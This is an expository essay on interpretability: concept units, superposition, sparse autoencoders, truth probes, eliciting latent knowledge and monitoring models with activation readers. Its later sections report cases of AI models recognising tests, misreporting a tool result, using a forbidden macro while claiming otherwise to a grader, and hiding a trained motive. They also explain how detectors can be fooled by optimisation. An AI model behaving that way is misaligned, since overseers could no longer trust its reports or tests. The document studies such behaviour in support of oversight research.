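A unit needs a score of only 0.04 to count as a detector. If a concept covers 2 percent of all pixels, a unit that is active on 0.5 percent of them passes when about 19 percent of its active area shows the concept. That is nearly ten times what chance would give, but most of the active area can still show something else, which explains how Gale and colleagues could find "bus detectors" whose top pictures often didn't show buses. The exact threshold matters less for comparing networks, because Bau and colleagues found that the networks ranked in the same order at other thresholds.

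"Network Dissection" summarises a layer by counting the different concepts that match at least one unit. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, human raters accepted 71 percent of the method's automatic names for units and 91 percent of the names that other people had written.

### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues tested whether units match more concepts than random directions do. They applied a random rotation Q to the 256 units of that same layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of all 256 old ones, with weights of magnitude about 1/16. The rotation loses no information, since a later layer can undo it, but it cut the number of matched concepts by 80 percent. Smaller rotations reduced the number less.

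*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the journal version of the study, adds two checks. The first applied ten random rotations to a network trained on scenes and ten to one trained on objects, which lowered the number of units that matched a concept in both. The second retrained the upper layers of the scene network, which raised its accuracy from 50.3 percent to 51.9 percent with the original units and to 51.7 percent with the rotated ones. The rotated layer was therefore almost as useful for the task, though far fewer of its units matched a concept.

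This is good evidence that the units of these networks are special. It also explains what Szegedy and colleagues saw. For some concepts, such as heads, the pictures that most activated a rotated unit looked highly consistent, but across the whole collection the unit overlapped with the concept less than the best original unit did.

However, the experiment doesn't show that single units are the best place to look. A random rotation tests typical directions, but someone searching for a concept wants the best one. Some mixtures of the 256 units may match heads better than any single unit does.

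### Textures without labels

Both rotated networks learned from labels. Zhou and colleagues also counted matched concepts in 12 networks that learned from unlabelled data through tasks such as colouring grey photographs, solving picture puzzles, putting video frames in order and predicting the sound that goes with a frame. All but one were versions of AlexNet.

These networks had many texture units but relatively few object units, and an AlexNet trained to classify scenes matched the most concepts. The colouring network, which received only grey pictures, had almost no colour units. The sound network had some units for objects and parts, perhaps because recognising people and cars helps to predict sounds. These differences fit the view that networks form units for things useful for their task.

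The team also trained a network to caption photographs, and the network formed many object units. This supports treating captions as a form of labelling, as with CLIP.

Le et al.'s success with faces, bodies and cats was therefore not typical of training without labels over the next five years. But these were early methods, and classifiers built on their features also did much worse than classifiers built on features learned with labels, so the counts may not apply to later models such as DINOv3.

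### Three concepts in two units

Even in a network whose units are special, many units respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a unit in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such units polysemantic.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which treats each concept as a direction in a layer. Two units have room for only two directions at right angles, but they can hold more concepts if the directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition.

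Their model squeezes a list of concepts x into a smaller number of units h and then tries to recover the list:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of W is the direction for concept i, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Suppose there are two units and three concepts, with directions 120 degrees apart: (0.5, 0.87) for cats, (0.5, −0.87) for cars and (−1, 0) for churches. Each pair has a dot product of −0.5, so each concept partly suppresses the other two. The table shows what happens when b is zero and each concept is either present (1) or absent (0).

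| The picture shows | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Recovered "cat" | Recovered "car" | Recovered "church" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A car | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A church | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A cat and a car | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network recovers a concept perfectly when it appears alone, and errors occur only when concepts appear together. For a cat, the sums for "car" and "church" are both −0.5, and ReLU turns them into zero.

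How much this matters depends on how common the concepts are. Suppose each appears in 1 percent of pictures, independently of the others. A network with one unit for cats, one for cars and none for churches has an average squared error of 0.01. With the overlapping directions, the average is about 0.00015. If each concept appears in half of all pictures, overlap is worse, with an error of 0.56 compared with 0.50.

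Unit 1 responds equally to cats and cars, so no threshold on it can separate them. Some sharing is unavoidable because three concepts must each affect at least one of only two units. Unit 2 does better, because it is positive only for a cat when a picture contains one concept. But if a car appears beside the cat, unit 2 falls to 0, the same as for a church. The weighted sum 0.5 × unit 1 + 0.87 × unit 2 is 1 for a cat, 0.5 for a cat and a car, and −0.5 for a car or a church. In this layer, a direction therefore detects cats more reliably than either unit.

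A layer in superposition can contain both a fairly good concept unit and a mixed one, so finding one good unit doesn't show that the rest of the layer works the same way.

### What small trained networks do

Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this kind on artificial data. When they gave a network two units and five concepts of different importance, the number of concepts it stored depended on how rare they were. When the concepts were common, the network stored the two most important and dropped the others. When each concept was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, arranged in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Networks without the final ReLU never stored more concepts than they had units.

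*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same model with equally important concepts. It describes an intermediate state in which the directions already overlap but the network still leaves some concepts out. A search for a concept's unit can therefore fail either because the network spreads the concept over several units or because it doesn't represent the concept.

Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. Bau and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. When they tripled the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet from 256 to 768 units, accuracy hardly changed but many more concepts had a matching unit. This would be expected if concepts had been sharing units because there were too few. Yet widening the layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, added few new concepts. Bau and colleagues suggest that the network may have reached the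 limit of its ability to separate concepts, or that few other concepts help it to recognise scenes.

Overlapping directions may also be related to adversarial examples. Elhage and colleagues found preliminary evidence for this, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) also connects the two. This may be because a tiny change to many pixels can slightly activate many concepts, and the resulting errors could add up where the concepts' directions overlap.

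Mixed units can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a network with a single unit that is either on or off. Each input has one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, and each feature predicts a different next word. If the unit comes on only for A, the network predicts that word perfectly but otherwise guesses among three, so its average error is ¾ · ln 3, or about 0.82. If the unit comes on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the error is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training to reduce this error therefore favours the mixed unit. They had tried to prevent mixed units by forcing language models to use very few units at a time, and gave up that approach partly for this reason.

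### From units to features

If concepts are directions, someone has to find the directions. One method is to train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a finished network. For an activation list x, it looks for an approximation

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)dᵢ,

where each dᵢ is a direction of length 1 and fᵢ(x) is a number that says how strongly feature i is present. Bricken et al.'s encoder computes each fᵢ(x) as a weighted sum followed by ReLU, just like an ordinary unit. Training minimises

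‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x),

in which x̂ is the approximation. There are usually more features than units, and the penalty keeps most of them at zero for any given input.

In the example with three concepts, a picture of a cat gives the activations (0.5, 0.87). A feature pointing in the "cat" direction reproduces them with a strength of 1, so the penalty is λ. Two features pointing along the units need strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, which raises the penalty to 1.37λ. Minimising the penalty therefore leads to the direction that matches the concept.

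*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) points out that this is sparse dictionary learning, a problem Olshausen and Field studied in the 1990s. Its objective is also close to the one Le and colleagues used.

| | Le et al.'s network | Sparse autoencoder on a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Video frames, then the output of the previous stage | Activations of another network |
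| Training error | Squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty | Squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty |
| What the penalty counts | The output of each pool of filters | The strength of each feature |
| Labels in the training error | None | None |
| Purpose | To learn features for recognising things | To split up what another network has learned |

When two concepts occur together, Le et al.'s penalty favours putting their filters in one pool, whereas a sparse autoencoder's penalty, which has no pools, favours merging them into one feature. Suppose the concepts have directions at right angles and always appear together, with strengths 3 and 4. In the autoencoder, two separate features incur a penalty of 7λ, while a single feature pointing in the combined direction has a strength of 5 and incurs a penalty of 5λ. A feature can therefore reflect what happened to occur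 together in the autoencoder's training data, as well as what the model distinguishes.

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a language model with one layer and 512 units. One of these units responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation lists and examined one with 4,096 features in detail. They judged the typical feature interpretable and described several that were more specific than any unit. Seven months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Willison (2024) reports in a blog post that they extracted millions of features, including some for sycophantic and sarcastic praise.

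The researcher chooses how many features an autoencoder learns, and Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on the same 512 units. They left open whether a model consists of such features or they are just a convenient description. They also had no satisfactory automatic measure of whether an autoencoder was working.

### Two runs, different features

If the features were parts of the model, two autoencoders trained on the same model should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared across runs.

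Paulo and Belrose saw the same problem in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several kinds of autoencoder. Autoencoders with the penalty described above were more stable than TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features for each input. They concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

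*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) offers a partial defence. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues estimated, for each feature, the probability that a similar one would appear in another run. Across models, layers and types of autoencoder, the stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare words or spellings.

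They also found that unstable features are not just noise. With artificial data, separate runs could recover the same small group of dimensions but divide it differently. Suppose a model represents colours as points on a circle. One autoencoder might learn three features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both can rebuild every colour equally well, but no feature from one run has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any feature from the other. This resembles the problem with ages and smiles, where the data alone did not determine which of two sets of axes to use.

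The two studies are compatible. Someone who finds a strong, stable feature for a concept has reason to think it reflects the model, and can check by retraining the autoencoder. The check is necessary even if the autoencoder performs well, since *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that similar functional behaviour doesn't guarantee the same features.

Single units don't have this problem, because everyone who opens the same model finds the same units. Retraining the model does change them, and few neurons had close counterparts in the comparison of five GPT-2 models. That doesn't show that features are more reproducible than units, because Paulo and Belrose compared autoencoders trained on the same model.

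### Features in networks that have learned nothing

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that the automatic scores for judging how interpretable features are do not separate trained language models from models with random weights. A high score is therefore not evidence that the model has learned the concept.

A network with random weights still turns different words into different activations, so an autoencoder could find a feature for the word "Tuesday" in it. The description "the word Tuesday" would predict very well when the feature is active, although the network has learned nothing about days of the week. Baek et al.'s face-selective units in untrained networks are a similar case, since the pictures already differ in ways that random weights can preserve.

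A defender of sparse autoencoders can reply that the scores are at fault. A trained model may have features for things that no particular word indicates, such as insincere praise, and these could get the same score as a "Tuesday" feature. This is a fair reply, but a researcher who claims to have found such a feature then needs to compare it with the best feature from an untrained copy of the model, much as Le and colleagues did with their face unit.

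### Labelled classifiers and a case for units

Anyone who has labelled examples of a concept can skip the autoencoder and train a simple classifier on the activations. The classifier learns one weight per unit, so it also finds a direction.

In theory, a classifier should detect a concept at least about as well as a feature in Bricken et al.'s autoencoder, if it has enough labels and the test examples resemble the training examples. The feature is a weighted sum with the negative values cut off, so setting a threshold on it amounts to setting a threshold on one direction, and the classifier can choose that direction or a better one. In Donnelly and Roegiest's tests of the sentiment network, classifiers that used all the units did better than the sentiment unit alone.

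A classifier can only find a concept that someone has thought of and labelled, while an autoencoder may find one that nobody expected. A classifier can also pick up information that the model never uses. Huang and colleagues, for instance, got good scores by combining 16 random neurons. A labelled classifier is therefore the strongest baseline for detecting a known concept, but it is of little help in exploring what a model might represent.

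There is also a case for going back to units to trace how a model arrived at one particular output. In layers where a function such as ReLU acts on each unit separately, the next layer receives the units' activations, so a trace through them leaves nothing out. An autoencoder only approximates those activations, and the part it misses may matter. Mixed units are also less of a problem for a single output. If a unit responds to cats and cars, and the picture contains a cat but no car, its activation is probably due to the cat.

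The other side replies that such a trace explains one input at a time. It may also involve hundreds of units, each needing a separate interpretation for each input. De Varda and colleagues found that the units of different language models matched only slightly better than random mixtures did, which gives no reason to expect that most of these units will have a simple meaning of their own.

### Directions for words a model might say

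A transformer passes a list of numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer, and each layer adds to it. No function acts on these numbers one by one, so Elhage and colleagues see no reason to expect a single position in the list to match a concept.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) look for directions in a model's activations without using an autoencoder or labelled examples. Their method, the Jacobian lens, computes one direction at each layer for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary. Changing the activations along that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token, either immediately or later in the text.

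To find the directions, the Anthropic team calculated

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t.

Here h_t is the residual stream in the chosen layer at position t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream in the last layer at the same position or a later one. The average is over the positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying J by the weights that turn the last layer into token scores gives the directions. Erhan et al. also used a gradient, but to measure how pixels affect a unit rather than how activations inside the model affect its output.

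Averaging across texts separates a general tendency from what happens in a single text. Suppose a layer has two activations. Raising the first by 1 raises the score for "France" by 0.9 in one text and 0.3 in another. For the second activation, the effects are 0.1 and 0.5. The direction for "France" is the pair of averages, (0.6, 0.3), and the activations (2, 1) give it a value of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.3 = 1.5.

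When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, it only counted. But directions for "halfway" and "done" were active while it counted, although neither word appeared in the request or the answer. The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so their directions overlap, as in superposition. Usually only a few are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that can be formed by combining a few of these directions.

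When researchers suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. According to Anthropic's summary, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. These interventions are stronger evidence than a list of top examples because they test whether the model uses the directions.

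However, the method covers only concepts that fit into one token, unless one uses an extension for longer phrases. Its read-outs are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model. The decomposition also depends on how many directions the researcher allows to be active at once, a number that Gurnee and colleagues admit is somewhat arbitrary.

The study is also recent, and it comes from the company that built the model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces only a small example on an open model. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the findings from a neuroscience perspective in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, but they exchanged several rounds of questions with a member of the team while the report was still changing, partly in response to them, so their commentary is not a replication.

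The main limitation in searching for a particular concept is that most of the model's features lie outside the J-space. The lens finds concepts that the model is ready to output as words. If the lens doesn't find a concept, the model may still represent it in another direction.

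## What does this tradition justify when someone searches a model for a chosen concept?

Suppose a developer wants to monitor a language model for deception. Networks have formed units for faces, trees and favourable reviews without labels for any of them, so it seems reasonable to look for a unit or direction that responds to deception and to watch its activation. The plan rests on five premises:

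1. Models trained without labels represent many concepts that people have names for.
2. The chosen concept corresponds to a unit or direction that the developer can find.
3. A few labelled examples are enough to find it.
4. The unit or direction also tracks the concept on kinds of input that the developer didn't test.
5. Acting on it, for example by raising its activation or rewarding the model for it, has the intended effect.

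There is good evidence that models represent many human concepts, but much less that a detector for one of these concepts keeps working on new kinds of input, or that acting on it does what the developer wants.

### Whether the model has the concept

Faces, sentiment and trees were all common in the training data or useful for the training task. Deception probably is too, because keeping track of who is lying helps a model predict the text of novels and court reports.

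A model may not divide concepts the way its developer does. It could represent lying, bluffing, sarcasm and fiction separately without representing deception as a whole. Similarly, a small model might have one feature for text in capitals, while a larger one might have separate features for acronyms, Python constants and shouting (Feucht and Bau, 2024, *Neuron Interpretation*). A broad concept can therefore be harder to find in a larger model, even though that model represents more.

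### Searching with labelled examples

The simplest method is to score every unit on labelled examples and keep the one with the fewest errors, which is how Le and colleagues found their face unit.

A sparse classifier extends this to small groups of units. Feucht and Bau describe work by Wes Gurnee and co-workers, who trained classifiers that could use at most k of a language model's units, so that k = 1 picks out a single unit. If accuracy rose from 75 percent with one unit to 95 percent with ten, the best unit would carry only part of the information. Gurnee's team found units in the middle layers that tracked one property of a text, such as whether it was Python code, and units in the early layers that responded to many unrelated phrases.

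The number of labelled examples needed depends on how many units there are to choose from. If a unit's activations are unrelated to the concept, the chance that it still ranks all n positive examples above all n negative ones is 1/C(2n, n), where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n examples out of 2n. The table applies this formula to 307,200 units, the number in GPT-2 XL.

| Labelled examples | Chance for one unrelated unit | Expected number of such units |
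|---|---|---|
| 5 positive, 5 negative | 1 in 252 | about 1,200 |
| 10 positive, 10 negative | 1 in 184,756 | 1.7 |
| 15 positive, 15 negative | 1 in 155 million | 0.002 |

Thirty examples can therefore rule out luck only for a unit that separates them perfectly. The face unit was right about 80 percent of the time. A unit no better than a coin flip has a 0.6 percent chance of getting at least 16 of 20 examples right, so about 1,800 of the 307,200 units would do so by luck. With 200 examples, practically none would get 160 right.

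Directions need more care because there are so many of them. In a layer of 4,096 units, some direction will almost always separate 20 examples perfectly, whatever their labels. The searcher has to restrict the classifier, for instance by penalising large weights, and test it on new examples.

A few examples can be enough when the model already has a strong unit for the concept. Radford et al.'s classifier for Yelp reviews levelled off after about ten examples. But adding more examples of the same kind doesn't help if they share something besides the concept. If all the deceptive texts are about money, a unit for money will score as well as a unit for deception.

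### Having a language model describe every unit

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) reversed the procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, so that anyone looking for a concept could search the descriptions.

Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain the steps in *Automated Interpretability*. The team ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and gave GPT-4 the 20 texts that most activated a unit, with the activation at each token. GPT-4 wrote a short description of the unit, which the team scored in the usual way, by the correlation between the activations predicted from the description and the real ones.

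The team also used a stricter score that measures the effect on the model's output. They replaced the unit's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much GPT-2's predictions of the next token changed. They then did the same with the unit's average activation, and calculated

score = 1 − (change with predicted activations / change with average activation).

If the changes are 0.02 and 0.05, the score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. This takes a lot of computation, so they mostly used the correlation.

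Most descriptions scored poorly. According to OpenAI's summary of the same name, just over 1,000 units (about 0.3 percent) had a description that scored at least 0.8, and most of those units were not very interesting. Scores also fell sharply for larger models. Even high-scoring descriptions often failed stricter tests by Huang and colleagues. When they intervened on the units, they found little or no sign that the units had the causal role their descriptions implied. A search of the descriptions for "deception" could therefore return units that don't track deception and miss units that do.

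The team had more success with directions. They started from a random direction, then repeatedly had GPT-4 describe it and adjusted the direction to fit the description better. In one layer, the directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's units. The procedure optimises the score, so some of this gain is expected. Someone searching for a chosen concept could keep the description fixed and adjust only the direction, but this would amount to training a classifier on labels from GPT-4.

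Later methods try to fix particular weaknesses. A description based only on what activates a unit leaves out what the unit does. A unit that activates on full stops, for example, might signal that a capital letter comes next, or it might count sentences. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) therefore also gives the describing model the words most associated with the unit's output. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) checks each description against new examples that activate the feature and against random ones. Random examples make this test easy to pass, as Huang et al.'s results showed.

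A system called MAIA goes further by running its own experiments: it can generate or edit pictures, look at a unit's activations and revise its guess about what the unit detects. Atkinson and Feucht report a test on pictures of dogs in which the background can give misleading clues to the breed. MAIA picked out units that tracked one breed regardless of background, and a classifier restricted to those units did better on the test pictures than one that used all the units. This is evidence that a careful search can find units that still track a concept when the background changes, though the test was small and artificial.

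### Searching for truth without labels

All of these methods need a person or a model to recognise the concept in examples. This is a problem if the concept is truth and the questions are too hard for people to answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method that uses no labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*.

The method turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", runs both through the model, and records the activations of a layer. The easiest difference to find within each pair would be the final "Yes" or "No". To remove it, the method subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts.

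It then looks for a direction θ and a constant b that give each text a probability of being true, p = sigmoid(θ·a + b), where a is the adjusted list of activations. Writing p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text, it minimises the average over all questions of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second prevents the method from giving every text a probability of 0.5. For p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0² + 0.5² = 0.25.

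The method outputs "yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5. But the loss is the same if true and false are swapped, so training doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment was more accurate, which relies on the labels a little. They also describe a way to choose the assignment without labels.

The table gives averages over ten datasets and five models. The last column gives the standard deviation of accuracy across different wordings of the question.

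| Method | Uses labels | Accuracy | Variation with wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers, adjusted for bias towards one answer | No | 67.2% | 6.1 |
| CCS | No | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| Main direction of difference within pairs | No | 70.1% | 4.1 |
| Classifier trained on the activations | Yes | 83.7% | 2.4 |

Burns and colleagues also placed incorrectly answered questions before each new question. This hardly affected most models, but the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS stayed above 82 percent. CCS therefore looks like it found a direction that tracks the model's internal knowledge rather than its output. However, they note that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. They did not test CCS on deceptive models.

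Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the loss isn't specific to truth. Any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter "k", can satisfy it perfectly. If h is 1 when the question has the property and 0 when it doesn't, then setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h gives two probabilities that add up to 1, one of which is always 0, so both terms of the loss are 0. The proof doesn't show that a direction for each property exists in a given model or that training would find it.

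To test what CCS finds in practice, the Google DeepMind team added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. In many of the 50 runs, CCS told the two words apart with 100 percent accuracy, and its accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to chance. In a more realistic version, each prompt stated the opinion of a character, Alice, and the methods without labels predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the direction may only have tracked whether two words in the prompt matched, not what Alice believed.

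These experiments explain why looking for the main direction of difference did almost as well as CCS, even though it doesn't use the logic of negation. Both methods find whatever stands out most in the activations, which in Burns et al.'s datasets was often the right answer. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the hidden assumption that knowledge is the most prominent feature left after removing the difference between "Yes" and "No".

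The classifier trained with labels worked well in all of Farquhar et al.'s experiments, so there is little reason to search without labels when reliable ones exist. Finding a chosen concept is still difficult for questions that lack reliable labels.

### What is true and what people would believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why labels may not be enough either. They imagine an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the video still shows the diamond.

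To predict that video, the model must have represented the tampering in some way. The developers therefore train an extra part, called the reporter, to answer questions from the model's internal activations. They can train it only on cases where people know the right answer, and they hope its answers will also be honest in harder cases.

A reporter would pass this training whether it reports what the model represents about the diamond (a direct translator) or what a person would conclude from the video (a human simulator).

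| Situation | In training? | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place, camera working | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond stolen, camera working | Yes | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, camera expertly tampered with | No | No | Yes |

Their training errors are identical, so the data gives no basis for choosing the honest one. If labellers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower error because it copies those mistakes.

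The search for a unit has the same problem. If a model has one unit for "the diamond is there" and another for "a person would think the diamond is there", both will score equally well on examples that people can label, so more labels of the same kind can't separate them.

In their report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that works even in the worst case, so a single plausible counterexample was enough for them to reject a method. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the model's internal state. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that uses this state as a source of random numbers to choose among the things a person might believe, so its answers vary but are no more honest.

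None of this shows how often real networks contain such a pair of units, or which one a search would find. The experiment with Alice is only weak evidence that the danger is real, since a classifier trained with labels avoided the mistake. But Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, because this helps predict what they write. If so, it would be easy to find a direction that fits people's answers but much harder to show that it represents the truth.

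### Whether a model represents that it is being tested

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic used activations to look for a model's awareness that it is being tested. This awareness matters directly for safety because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Sometimes the model writes that it suspects a test, but it could also represent this without writing it.

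In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built an autoencoder that encodes a language model's activations as text. One copy of the model turns a list of activations h into a description z, and a second copy turns z back into a list of activations ĥ. Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², which favours descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction. The trained versions explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

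The training doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. The team first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of texts, which kept the descriptions in plain language. They later checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French, which made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

To measure awareness of being tested, they picked 50 random tokens from a model's response and had the autoencoder describe the activations at each. A grading model judged whether each description referred to a test, and one positive judgement was enough to flag the whole transcript. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives these rates for Claude Opus 4.6:

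| Source of the transcripts | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability | 26% |
| Ordinary conversations on claude.ai | under 1% |

None of the model's outputs in the test of destructive actions mentioned its suspicion. In another sample of ordinary use, 2 of 50 programming sessions were flagged, both of them conversations about designing tests.

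The low rates for ordinary use are important because one description is enough to flag a transcript, so each description adds another chance of a false alarm. If each of 50 descriptions had an independent 3 percent chance of a false alarm, 1 − 0.97⁵⁰ = 78 percent of ordinary transcripts would be flagged. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97 percent of them. Given the low rates, the model's errors on ordinary transcripts must be much rarer than 3 percent.

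Nobody can give a hit rate, because nobody can observe whether the model represents that it is in a test. The team instead changed things that should affect whether it does. For example, they flagged fewer transcripts when they made the test scenarios more realistic. This supports the measure, but it may detect something weaker than a suspicion of being tested. One description that counted as awareness reads "Consistent with swebench task format", which may only mean that the model recognised a familiar type of text.

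The descriptions also contain many false statements, such as that the input included phrases that were not there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated over several tokens were more often true. But they could check only claims about the input, not claims about the model's reasoning.

The results on deception are case studies without error rates. In one, the team rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 as if the calculator had returned it. Descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the false report, so the team concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but not planned to deceive. A second method for tracing the model's computation confirmed that it had worked out 491 beforehand. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used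 a macro after instructions not to, and added a line to its program stating that it had used none. The descriptions called this line a way to mislead the task's grader.

A more demanding test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. An automated investigator had to identify the motive without access to the training data. According to Anthropic, it succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with the autoencoder and in less than 3 percent with other tools. The autoencoder clearly helped, but the investigator still failed in at least 85 percent of attempts, even though the model was known to have a hidden motive.

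Other researchers train a model to answer questions about activations directly. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) report in *Activation Oracles* that such models match or beat the best earlier methods on auditing tests. The training needs questions with known answers, so these models depend more on generalising from cases that people can check.

### Human values as a ready-made target

Some researchers hope to use a model's concepts as well as read them. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), AI alignment theorist John Wentworth argues that a model trained only to predict might already contain a usable concept of human values. Developers could then train an AI system to pursue what this concept represents, without having to define human values themselves.

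Wentworth points out that a simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the information about its trees, but no single part of it represents a tree. Some trained networks, however, have a single unit or direction for trees. He explains this by arguing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, meaning a summary that keeps the information about an object that matters far away from it and drops the rest. The exact position of each leaf has no noticeable effect a kilometre away, but knowing that a tree stands there helps to predict what other trees look like. A network with limited capacity should therefore learn such summaries.

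Wentworth thinks the same probably applies to people and their values, and estimates a 70 percent chance that a broad class of predictive models will represent human values in a simple way. The next step is to train a second system on human feedback and give it access to the first model. The feedback will be an imperfect guide to what people value. He hopes the second system will use the first model's concept of values to predict the feedback, because this is easier than learning how the feedback came about.

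This requires feedback good enough to single out human values but too poor for the system to learn the feedback's errors. Wentworth says this range of quality may not exist and gives the step a 10 to 20 percent chance of working. Multiplying that by the other estimate gives 7 to 14 percent, in line with his overall figure of about 10 percent.

The evidence from concept units supports the beginning of this argument better than the rest. Networks do form units for trees, but the image generator used more than one unit even for this concept. Feucht and Bau report that switching off twenty tree units removed more than half of the tree pixels, but not all. Values are harder to search for because people disagree about what is valuable, whereas they can easily label pictures of trees. Wentworth also admits that researchers might not recognise the right representation if they saw it.

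The latent-knowledge problem is also more serious here. A model of human writing probably represents what various groups say about values, and people's feedback will often match one of these concepts better than it matches what those people would want on reflection. Training would then favour the wrong target for the same reason that labelling mistakes favour the human simulator.

### Optimising against a detector

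Using a detector as a search target is riskier than using it to sort ordinary inputs, because a search for high activations will also find the detector's errors. Suppose a unit's activation averages 3 for pictures with a face and 0 for pictures without one, with random variation of standard deviation 1 in both cases. A threshold of 1.5 then classifies 93 percent of each kind correctly. But the highest activation among 100 pictures without a face is typically about 2.5, and among a million it is about 4.9. Searching a million faceless pictures for the highest activation will therefore turn up one that activates the unit more strongly than a typical face does.

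Activation maximisation searches far more efficiently than this because it follows the gradient. On large image classifiers, the plain version usually produces images that look like television static, and Szegedy and colleagues made a classifier stop recognising cars with only tiny changes to the images. So the method Erhan et al. introduced to show what a unit responds to can also produce inputs that activate the unit without containing the concept.

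A system that chooses among plans does something similar. If the guardian of the diamond picks the plan that most strongly activates a "diamond is safe" unit, it will favour both plans that protect the diamond and plans that activate the unit without protecting the diamond. The more plans it considers, the more likely it is to find one of the second kind.

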